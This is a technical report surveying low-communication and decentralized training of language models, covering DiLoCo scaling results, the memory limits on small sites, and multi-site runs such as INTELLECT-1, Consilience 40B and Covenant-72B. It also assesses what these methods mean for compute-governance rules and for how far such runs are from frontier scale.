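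Each batch of text is only a sample of the data, so its gradient contains random error. If the replicas synchronize at every step, averaging removes much of this error before the next step. In DiLoCo, each replica accumulates its own errors for H inner steps, computing each new gradient from a position that its earlier errors have shifted. Averaging at the end of the round cancels much of the resulting divergence, but the compute that went into it has contributed little to the shared model.

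Adding replicas makes the errors larger. Researchers usually hold the global batch (the total number of tokens that all replicas process in one step) fixed, so with eight replicas, each gets an eighth of the batch and computes a noisier gradient. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyzes a simplified DiLoCo mathematically and shows that several replicas produce more noise than one at the same global batch and step sizes. In this analysis, adding a replica always helps if it has a full-size batch of its own, but the run then uses more compute.

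*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the damage partly to the inner optimizer. AdamW scales each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, and small batches make that estimate unreliable. The result also depends on whether replicas average before or after applying the optimizer. For example, an extreme optimizer might use only the sign of each gradient. If two replicas compute gradients of 0.9 and −0.1 for the same parameter, averaging them first gives 0.4 and a full step. If each replica takes its own step first, the two steps cancel when averaged.

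Longer rounds give the replicas more time to diverge. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas and retuned the settings for each round length (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026). The final loss was 2.950 with 30 inner steps per round, 2.976 with 120 and 3.008 with 240, so exchanging updates an eighth as often raised the loss by 2 percent.

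### The DiLoCo scaling laws

The main evidence on how these drawbacks change with model size comes from a Google paper, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas, which synchronized every 30 steps. For each combination, they searched for the best batch size and step sizes. They then used trends fitted to the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, without a full search.

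The table shows the loss of ordinary training and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
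| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

More replicas generally meant a higher loss, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. Larger models also coped better with long rounds, in tests of up to 300 inner steps. Charles and colleagues summarized the results in a single formula for a model with N parameters and M replicas:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

In this formula, each doubling of the number of replicas (M) raises the loss by 0.8 percent at every model size (N), but the table shows the penalty shrinking as models grow. When the team left the 2.4-billion-parameter results out of the fit, a formula in which the effect of M depends on N predicted them better.

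It is unclear how far the improvement continues. The team also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas. If those curves are extended, four replicas should catch up with ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters and eight at roughly 10 billion. In the actual runs, four replicas were still 0.3 percent behind at 10 billion. The trend may have flattened, or the extrapolated settings may have been slightly wrong for those models.

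A 1 percent difference in loss matters because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the ordinary runs, loss was proportional to N^(−0.095). Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute was 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and loss was proportional to compute^(−0.048). If splitting a run multiplies its loss by x, an ordinary run could reach the same loss with about x^21 times less compute. That smaller amount is the split run's quality-adjusted compute.

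With eight replicas, the 35-million-parameter run used about 2.2 times as much compute as an equally good ordinary run would have needed. At 2.4 billion parameters, the factor was about 1.25. Epoch AI concludes from the same study that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, which is within this range. For a large model split among eight or ten cloud providers, 1.5 may be somewhat too high.

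### From eight replicas to thousands

Epoch AI made a rough extrapolation, which it describes as naive. If every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, then 10,000 nodes, or about 4.4 such increases, would need 1.5^4.4, or about 6, times as much compute as a single site.

Horoi and colleagues have since tested up to 128 replicas, and their results suggest that the extra compute needed rises faster. The table converts their results for a 512-million-parameter model into compute, using the method above and the losses from their ordinary runs. Each figure is the compute a method used divided by the compute it would have needed to reach the same loss with one replica. IsoLoCo is the researchers' improved version of DiLoCo.

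| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The rule's estimate of wasted compute is accurate at eight replicas but far too low at 64, where DiLoCo wastes more compute than Epoch AI estimates for 10,000 replicas. With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863. An ordinary run of the 178-million-parameter model reached a loss nearly as low, 2.881, with about an eighth of the compute.

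These models are small, which exaggerates the problem. The penalty from using 64 replicas fell from 10.9 percent of the loss at 178 million parameters to 8.7 percent at 512 million. Large models also train on larger batches, so each replica gets more text per step. In the 512-million-parameter test, 64 replicas shared about 2 million tokens, or 33,000 each. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens would give 64 replicas almost a million each, but 10,000 replicas would get only 6,300 each. A developer could enlarge the batch, but only within limits. Charles and colleagues found that the best global batch roughly doubled between one replica and eight, so each replica's share fell to about a quarter.

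The penalty for using dozens of replicas may therefore be much smaller for a frontier-scale model than the table indicates. For thousands of replicas, a factor of 6 looks optimistic with plain DiLoCo, and no one has measured it directly.

Better averaging could reduce this penalty. IsoLoCo treats the averaged change to each weight matrix as a combination of independent directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to their mean. In a test with eight replicas, this lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.950 to 2.889. Reducing only the strongest directions lowered it to 2.894, so most of the benefit came from preventing a few directions from dominating the update. With 32 or more replicas, combining IsoLoCo with Muon, an inner optimizer that evens out updates in a similar way, gave the lowest loss of any method tested. The largest model tested had a billion parameters.

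### Why studies disagree about quality

In some experiments, including the 2023 ones with eight replicas, DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training, partly because of batch size. Ordinary training gets worse quickly when the batch exceeds its best size, while DiLoCo's performance hardly changes. In the 2023 comparison, both methods used a batch eight times larger than the one-replica run. When Charles and colleagues let each method use its own best batch size, ordinary training beat DiLoCo with eight replicas at every model size they tested.

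DiLoCo also has an advantage unrelated to splitting. Even with a single replica, which has no others to communicate with, the outer step still adds momentum every H steps, and this version did better than ordinary training at every size in the table. At 10 billion parameters, one replica and two both reached a loss of 2.086, compared with 2.090 for ordinary training. The two-replica run is evidence that a developer can split a run in two with almost no penalty, but weaker evidence that splitting improves the model, since a single site could use the same outer step.

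Douillard and colleagues tested Streaming DiLoCo on models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters and found that it performed about as well as ordinary training, though ordinary training usually did slightly better.

In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report the least favorable result. They added DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, and trained a model with about 550 million parameters on eight replicas. After pretraining, the model's loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than without DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues had found a gap of only 0.045 with the same number of replicas and a model of the same size.

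The gap widened when Acker and colleagues trained the models to hold conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent, the ordinary model scored 33 percent and the DiLoCo model 25 percent. On a combined measure of chat tasks, the ordinary model scored 0.119 and the DiLoCo model 0.016. Switching to ordinary training after pretraining did not help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas' internal representations had diverged in a way that averaging could not repair.

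The nanochat replicas synchronized every 100 steps during pretraining instead of every 30, but Horoi and colleagues' results suggest that this explains only a small part of the gap. Nanochat also uses Muon alongside AdamW, but Acker and colleagues took DiLoCo's settings from the earlier scaling study, which used AdamW alone, and do not report a search for better ones. Poor tuning is therefore a likely cause of the high pretraining loss. The ordinary model was only slightly better than guessing on some tests, so a moderate loss of quality could remove most of its measurable ability.

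Even so, the experiment covers how models respond to further training after pretraining, which the scaling study did not test. Charles and colleagues measured loss and three benchmarks straight after pretraining. A developer splitting a run for the first time would also have to search for good settings, which would take more compute.

### The memory floor

In data parallelism, every site needs a complete replica. With 32-bit numbers, training with AdamW takes 16 bytes per parameter:

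4 (parameter) + 4 (gradient) + 8 (AdamW's two running averages) = 16 bytes

The extra numbers that DiLoCo stores can stay in the computer's main memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes of memory on the chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 14 of them before counting the intermediate results of each step. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes could hold at most 1.5 billion parameters.

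Chips with fast enough links can share a replica, so the memory limit applies to the site as a whole. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) explains that the usual method splits each layer among many chips, which then have to exchange data at every layer. This exchange is the main reason large clusters have links approaching a terabyte per second.

Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. By the calculation above, they could hold at most 80 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice. Using lower-precision numbers would raise this limit.

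A ceiling on parameters matters because of the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a 2022 language model from DeepMind. According to this law, the best use of a given amount of compute is to increase the model and its training text together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The law describes the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. More text reduces only the last term. If a site cannot hold a larger model, the middle term stays where it is, and each additional token improves the model less than the one before.

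The table shows the best model size at three levels of compute and how much text an 80-billion-parameter model would have to train on to use the same compute.

| Training compute | Best model size | Tokens for an 80-billion-parameter model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 2.1 trillion | 26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 21 trillion | 260 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 210 trillion | 2,600 |

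The treaty draft would ban training at 10^24 FLOP. At that scale, 16 chips can hold a model close to the best size, so limited memory adds little protection. At 10^26 FLOP, the largest model that 16 chips can hold is less than a tenth of the best size. If the limit fell to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues accept may be necessary, a site could hold at most 40 billion parameters. That is the best size for about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the compute that suits the 80-billion-parameter model 16 chips can hold.

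Overtraining means training a model on more text than the law recommends. Developers often do it on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it is finished, so moderate overtraining would add little to the drawbacks they already accept. It also doesn't seem to worsen the replica penalty. Charles and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times the recommended amount of text, with as many as four replicas, and the gaps between methods stayed about the same.

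Site size therefore affects both penalties. Splitting the same total compute among smaller sites requires more replicas. Smaller sites also hold smaller models, which are harmed more by each additional replica. A later section describes a simulation that combines these penalties.

### Dividing the model among machines

A developer can get around a memory limit by dividing the model. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. It processes a small batch of text and passes the results, called activations, to the machine with the next stage. Gradients return along the same route. Each machine needs memory only for its own stage, but the stages must exchange data for every small batch, many times in each training step.

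*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a pipeline inside each site and DiLoCo between sites. Its largest model had 107 billion parameters and ran on 160 Nvidia A800 chips, with software limiting the links between replicas to 1 Gbps. At this size, updates had to be compressed because, by the paper's estimate, three sites training a 100-billion-parameter model would need 1.2 hours to exchange uncompressed updates after about eight minutes of computing. DiLoCoX simplifies the update matrices and sends them as 4-bit numbers, and each site keeps training during the exchange. It processed 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 10.4 for ordinary data parallelism over the same slow links.

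The result is better evidence about speed than about quality. Training lasted only 4,000 steps and ended with a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. That difference is larger than any gap in the Google scaling study, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. Both losses are high for models of this size, so the run shows little about a fully trained model. The links were simulated, and each site's chips together still held the whole model. DiLoCoX thus removes the need to fit a replica on one chip, but it doesn't reduce the minimum memory a site needs.

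To lower that floor, the stages themselves have to communicate over slow links. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) argues that this becomes easier as models grow, which it calls the square-cube law. If a stage multiplies two n-by-n matrices, it performs about n³ operations but sends only n² numbers. Doubling n therefore means eight times as much computing but only four times as much data to send. In a language model with a fixed amount of text per batch, doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the computing and doubles the traffic. In both cases, the machine spends a larger share of its time computing.

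Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with V100 chips and 500 Mbps links. The chips were busy 18 percent of the time when running a small model, BERT, and 82 percent with layers as wide as GPT-3's. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, reduced these figures to 3 and 60 percent. An H100 would be idle for a larger share of the time than a V100 over the same link, because it would finish its work sooner and then wait for data.

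Their system, SWARM, also handles unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and a routing program sends each small batch to one of them, favoring the faster ones. If a machine disappears, the program uses another, and if a stage falls behind, machines from other stages move to it. The team trained a language model with SWARM for about four weeks on 400 cheap T4 chips that the cloud provider could reclaim at any time. The model's progress was similar to that of a conventional run on 128 A100s.

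Each stage of the model used the same layer 16 times, so the model had only 1 billion distinct parameters but required as much computing as one with 13 billion. Reusing layers reduced both memory use and traffic. With repeated layers, the T4s reached 92 percent of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, compared with 46 percent with ordinary layers. On the faster A100s, the figures were 66 and 32 percent.

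Compression between stages is harder than compression between replicas, because an error in one layer's output affects every later layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, found a way to avoid the error. The method, which the start-up Pluralis Research developed under the name Protocol Models, restricts what each layer can add to the activations. In their main experiments, activations have 4,096 numbers per token, but all the additions lie in a shared subspace that 40 numbers can describe. A machine subtracts a fixed part that every machine has stored and sends the 40 numbers:

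compressed = (activations − fixed part) × U

activations = compressed × Uᵀ + fixed part

Here U is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 40 columns that all the machines share. The receiver recovers the activations exactly, with 100 times less traffic. This requires restricting the model's weights, which could in principle make the model less capable.

The restriction did no visible harm in the tests. A two-billion-parameter model trained over 80 Mbps links ran at 98 percent of the speed it reached with 100 Gbps links, and its perplexity on one dataset was 23.0 compared with 23.1. An eight-billion-parameter model on 64 chips in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia trained as fast as it did in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower. The team trained only one model, with 640 million parameters, on the full 20 tokens per parameter, so these experiments don't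 show whether the restriction would limit a large, fully trained model.

In a longer run, described in *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They divided the model into seven stages and ran it on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, plus a few machines that Pluralis operated. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63 percent as many tokens as an H100 cluster, and its final loss was close to that of a centralized run. Another Pluralis paper, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), calls this kind of training "well established". That description is fair for models of about 8 billion parameters, but the approach is untested for much larger ones.

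Avraham and colleagues expect larger models to need less bandwidth per unit of computing, for the same reason as in the square-cube law. But a model too large for its machines needs more stages, and each extra stage delays every batch. In the 2026 run, delays and slow chips limited speed more than bandwidth did.

Dividing the model doesn't remove the replica penalty either. Many machines in Agora held copies of the same stage and trained them separately, averaging 5 percent of the weights every 20 steps. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the number of copies per stage, whatever the model's size. A developer with thousands of small machines would need either more copies, which would increase drift, or more stages, which would increase delay.

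## Training runs carried out across distant sites

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, simulated links or both. Several organizations have trained larger models over real long-distance connections. The table compares four of these runs. Google owned all the hardware in the first, and many separate owners contributed hardware to the other three. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

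| | Google's US test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published April 2026 | October to November 2024 | 2025 | Published March 2026 |
| Parameters | 12 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | Not published | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | Not published | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
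| Hardware | 8 replicas in four US regions | Up to 14 servers in eight data centers on three continents | Servers connected over the internet | Up to 20 replicas at a time |
| Owners | Google | 30 contributors | Participants approved by Nous Research | At least 70 participants |
| Link speed | 2 to 5 Gbps | 0.5 to 4 Gbps | Ordinary internet | 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 Gbps up (as stated) |
| Exchanges | One fragment per step | Every 38 minutes | Every step, compressed | Every 20 minutes |
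| Single-site comparison | Speed only | Other developers' models | Other developers' models | Other developers' models |

### Runs within one company

Google and OpenAI have not published enough about their multi-site runs for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 to include those runs in the table. For the later Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several buildings close to one another, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The company has campuses that suit this approach. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, describes three Google sites around Omaha, Nebraska, that are about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. SemiAnalysis expected the four sites to form a single training cluster with a gigawatt of power by 2026.

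A company that controls the fiber between its sites doesn't necessarily need DiLoCo. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, after a baseline run on 3,072 chips in one data center. It split the data sent between the sites into chunks and transmitted them while the chips were computing. At two bytes per entry, the gradient of a model this size is 680 gigabytes. If a step takes 30 seconds, sending the gradient within the step requires a link of about 180 Gbps. Dedicated fiber can carry that much, which is far more than an ordinary internet connection can.

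Smaller customers can now buy this kind of connection. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart that work as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The sites belong to the data center operator QTS, and 12 strands of fiber from Zayo connect them. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on similar networks between regions because clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing the power and cooling of single sites.

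These products weaken any rule that counts chips in a single data center, as the cluster clause of Executive Order 14110 did. They have less effect on a per-provider cap, because the customer still buys all its compute from one seller, and that seller can add up the total.

Distance itself is a minor obstacle. If two clusters were 9,000 miles apart, a signal in optical fiber would take about 0.15 seconds to travel there and back. If each training step lasts several seconds, this delay adds little time, even when the clusters exchange data at every step.

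Google's long-distance test used Decoupled DiLoCo, the version in which each replica trains at its own speed. The team placed three replicas in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in one data center, because each exchange finished while the chips were computing the next step. If the model were split into 24 fragments, as in the team's other experiments, each exchange would involve about 500 million parameters. At 16 bits each, that is one gigabyte, which would take 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at the speeds Google reported.

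Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was at least 10 to 20 times slower. In Google's announcement, Douillard says the advantage was more than 20 times, but the technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, calls the test "a somewhat contrived comparison". The team had not reserved extra bandwidth between the sites, as a company would before a large run using ordinary data parallelism. The result is still good evidence that eight distant replicas can train at full speed over modest links. Google published only the speed of the 12-billion-parameter model's training, not how well the model performed. The test also used only Google's hardware, so it didn't have to work across providers.

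### Runs on hardware from many owners

INTELLECT-1 was the first model with 10 billion parameters to be trained across distant sites. Prime Intellect, the start-up that also ran the reinforcement learning experiment with volunteers, trained it over 42 days in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates, which together cut traffic by a factor of 400. Each replica ran on a server with eight H100s, and the run used at most 14 replicas, or 112 chips, at once.

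A round of local training took 38 minutes. The time for the exchange that followed depended on where the servers were:

| Location of servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The chips sat idle during the exchanges, since this version of DiLoCo did not overlap training with communication. Streaming DiLoCo, published two months later, could have avoided much of this idle time. Connections between continents were also erratic, and some exchanges took twice as long as the median. The servers passed updates around a ring, where one slow link delayed them all, so a program kept measuring the connections and rearranging the ring to avoid the slowest ones.

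Nous Research attempted a much larger run with Consilience 40B. Its network, Psyche, uses a successor to DeMo that highly compresses the updates from each step and sends them during the next one. Nous had already used the software to train a 15-billion-parameter model in 2024, according to its announcement, *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. VentureBeat reported that in an earlier test, the method reduced the data exchanged from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes.

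Nous Research planned in *Democratizing AI* to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The published model had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6 percent of the planned number. Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever and said the company was moving "from provability to performance", with experiments on data and further training of a model from ByteDance. Consilience is evidence that a network of this kind can train a 40-billion-parameter model on more than a trillion tokens, but not that it can finish a run as large as Nous planned.

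When Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues published *Covenant-72B* in March 2026, the run it describes was the largest pre-training run, in both parameters and compute, that separate owners had carried out over the internet. The company Covenant AI organized it using SparseLoCo, which sends only a small part of each update. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter replica takes 1,152 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes, would have been too small.

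In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps, and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. Each replica processed about 393,000 tokens per step, and an average of 16.9 replicas contributed to each round. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens required about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days if the run never paused.

The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. Compression shrinks each update from 288 gigabytes to about 2, but every participant has to download all the others' updates. With 20 participants, that is about 37 gigabytes per round, which would take 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second and leave the chips busy only about two-thirds of the time. If the paper means 500 megabytes per second (4 Gbps), which is ordinary for a data center but not for a home, the download takes about 75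 seconds, roughly matching the 70-second figure.

This way of sharing updates also becomes harder with more participants. With 100 replicas instead of 20, each would have to download almost 200 gigabytes per round. The ring in INTELLECT-1 avoids this problem because each server sends about the same amount of data however many take part. But a ring depends on every link, while Covenant's participants could upload their updates separately to online storage.

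Neither completed run needed to be distributed, because a single cloud provider could supply enough hardware for either. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s at once, and 20 Covenant participants with the minimum hardware would have had 160 B200s. Prime Intellect chose a centralized cluster for its next large post-training run, INTELLECT-3, according to Epoch AI.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A single INTELLECT-1 server had half that amount, while eight B200s come to about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the limit. Both runs used enough compute to require approval under the draft, but not enough to be banned.

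### Coordinating separate owners

INTELLECT-1 began with four servers and grew to 14 as contributors joined. A new server first had to copy the model from another one, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues paused the whole run during the copying, because they found that letting the other servers keep training led to small jumps in the loss when the new one joined. The pauses added little time overall, since a new server arrived only every few days. When four of 12 servers dropped out at the same time, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

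Covenant let participants come and go without approval and paid them in cryptocurrency for useful work. It kept more participants active than it needed so that it could replace any who left. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and the system used 16.9 of these updates. If the other participants also did a full round of training, the total compute used was about 44 percent more than the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP that went into the model. The 94.5 percent figure does not include this waste. Some of the rejected updates may have been copies or fakes that took little compute, so 44 percent is probably an upper estimate.

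Paying strangers creates an incentive to cheat. Covenant's software tested a sample of the updates by measuring the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying each one. It also checked whether the update improved the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, as it should if the participant had trained on the assigned text rather than copied someone else's update. The software also scaled updates to a typical size so that no single one could dominate the average.

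Nous had not solved the problem of verifying participants' work when it started Consilience. It planned to give some of the work to two participants and check that their results were similar, but results differ slightly even when both participants are honest. A test that is too strict rejects honest work, while one that is too loose lets an attacker gradually steer the model. Nous therefore began with participants it had approved.

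A developer that divides a run among machines it rents or owns would still have to handle failures and slow links, but it would need few of these defenses because it could trust those machines to do the work. In that respect, compute structuring is technically easier than the runs by Prime Intellect and Covenant.

INTELLECT-1 is the clearest case of a training run spread across servers from different providers. Its 30 contributors included the AI companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI, the GPU rental company Hyperbolic, and individuals who used pseudonyms. The public record for Covenant consists of account numbers on a blockchain, which can change hands. It shows that there were at least 70 participants but not which companies supplied their chips, so several participants could have rented from the same cloud. Neither of Nous's two accounts of Consilience names the owners of the hardware.

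Spreading a run across providers also doesn't hide it. Prime Intellect published a live dashboard of INTELLECT-1 and thanked its contributors by name. Nous and Covenant coordinated their runs on public blockchains, and every Covenant update passed through Cloudflare's storage service. These organizers wanted attention. Their runs are strong evidence that the technology works across hardware with separate owners, but they don't test whether cloud providers would notice a customer who kept such a run quiet.

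### Quality compared with single-site models

To measure how much performance a model loses when its training is split across sites, a developer has to train it twice, once at one site and once across several, with the same data and compute. This doubles the cost, so controlled comparisons are rare for large models.

Google has made the most careful comparisons of low-communication and ordinary training, using smaller versions of its open Gemma 4 models. These runs were separate from the 12-billion-parameter test and were designed to compare the training methods rather than to cover long distances. The results are still relevant to distant sites, because the connection affects the model only through which updates arrive and when. The largest Gemma model had 9 billion parameters and trained on 141 billion tokens. With eight replicas, it averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on vision benchmarks,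 compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training.

Longer training did not widen the gap. In another experiment, the team trained a two-billion-parameter model on between 26 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens. Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.7 points behind on text benchmarks and 0.6 behind on vision at 26 billion tokens, but 0.4 points ahead on text and 1.5 ahead on vision at 1.3 trillion.

Google also tested whether such models respond normally to further training, which the nanochat experiment by Acker and colleagues had called into question. It gave five-billion-parameter models the same short course of post-training:

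| Test | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (several languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

The DiLoCo models did worse on knowledge and better on mathematics. The two differ from each other by almost 7 points in mathematics, so some of the variation is probably chance. Neither showed the collapse seen in the nanochat results, which supports the view that poor pre-training caused it, rather than DiLoCo itself. Each of these models used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in pre-training, half as much as INTELLECT-1.

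Nous has compared distributed and conventional training on a larger model, but only for post-training. It trained Hermes 4.3, which is based on ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter model, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche nodes in different data centers. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the Psyche run processed data about as fast as a centralized run, and its model scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The two versions used different optimizers, so the higher score may have come from the optimizer rather than the network. Post-training also changes a model much less than pre-training does, so a method that works for post-training may still be inefficient for pre-training.

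The three pre-training runs on hardware from many owners have been compared only with models that other developers trained on different data. Lidin and colleagues tested all of them in the same way. The MMLU benchmark covers academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most likely continuation of a text. Guessing scores about 25 percent on MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

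| Model | Sites | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Many | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | Many | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Many | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
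| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 did about as well as one would expect from its compute, or somewhat worse. In its developers' own tests, it scored 37.5 on MMLU, between LLaMA-7B at 35.1 and LLaMA-13B at 46.9, and it trailed both on HellaSwag. Those two models were trained on the same number of tokens as INTELLECT-1, but Meta released them in early 2023, and INTELLECT-1 had newer and better datasets. Epoch AI estimates that its overall ability matches that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. No one has trained the same model at a single site for comparison, so it is unclear how much of any shortfall came from splitting the run.

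Consilience used more than three times as much compute as LLaMA-2-7B but did worse on every test, and on MMLU it did no better than guessing. This may be partly because Nous chose broad data over text that would raise benchmark scores, and left out the usual final phase on higher-quality data. The run also stopped at 6 percent of its planned length, so it may not have reached the stage where developers usually reduce the step size, which improves a model noticeably. The compression may have done damage too. It isn't clear which of these mattered most.

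Covenant-72B is the strongest result. It matched LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with a little over half as much compute, though it trailed on HellaSwag. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant could draw on three more years of progress in data selection. The last 14 billion tokens of its training data also included many examples of questions and instructions, which tend to raise scores on tests like MMLU. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not fully controlled".

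Results after further training were mixed. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3 on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 19.1 for K2's chat version, and followed instructions more reliably. But it scored 63.9 on simpler mathematics problems, compared with 79.0 for K2. Differences in the post-training data could explain both the better and the worse results. The benchmark results make a severe loss of quality unlikely, but they are not enough to tell whether the run wasted none of its compute or a third of it.

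## How far split runs are from frontier scale

By late 2026, the largest decentralized run had used about 1/2,000 as much compute as the largest run with a published estimate. Multi-site training by a single company could already reach frontier scale if the company paid for fiber between distant data centers, but most companies have found it simpler to build one very large site.

### Decentralized training at the end of 2025

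Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26. It also reported that the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was computing at an effective 9 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly 300 times less than the 3 × 10^20 or so that a leading data center could sustain in training.

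The second comparison probably overstates the network's speed. Templar was then training Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP over 81 days, an average of only about 7 × 10^16 operations per second. At that speed the network was more than 4,000 times slower than the data center.

Decentralized training was growing faster, though. Its largest projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year:

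years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(4)

A 1,000-fold gap would close in 5.0 years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which implies a gap of about 2,000-fold. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, which gives 5.4 years, so rounding may explain the difference.

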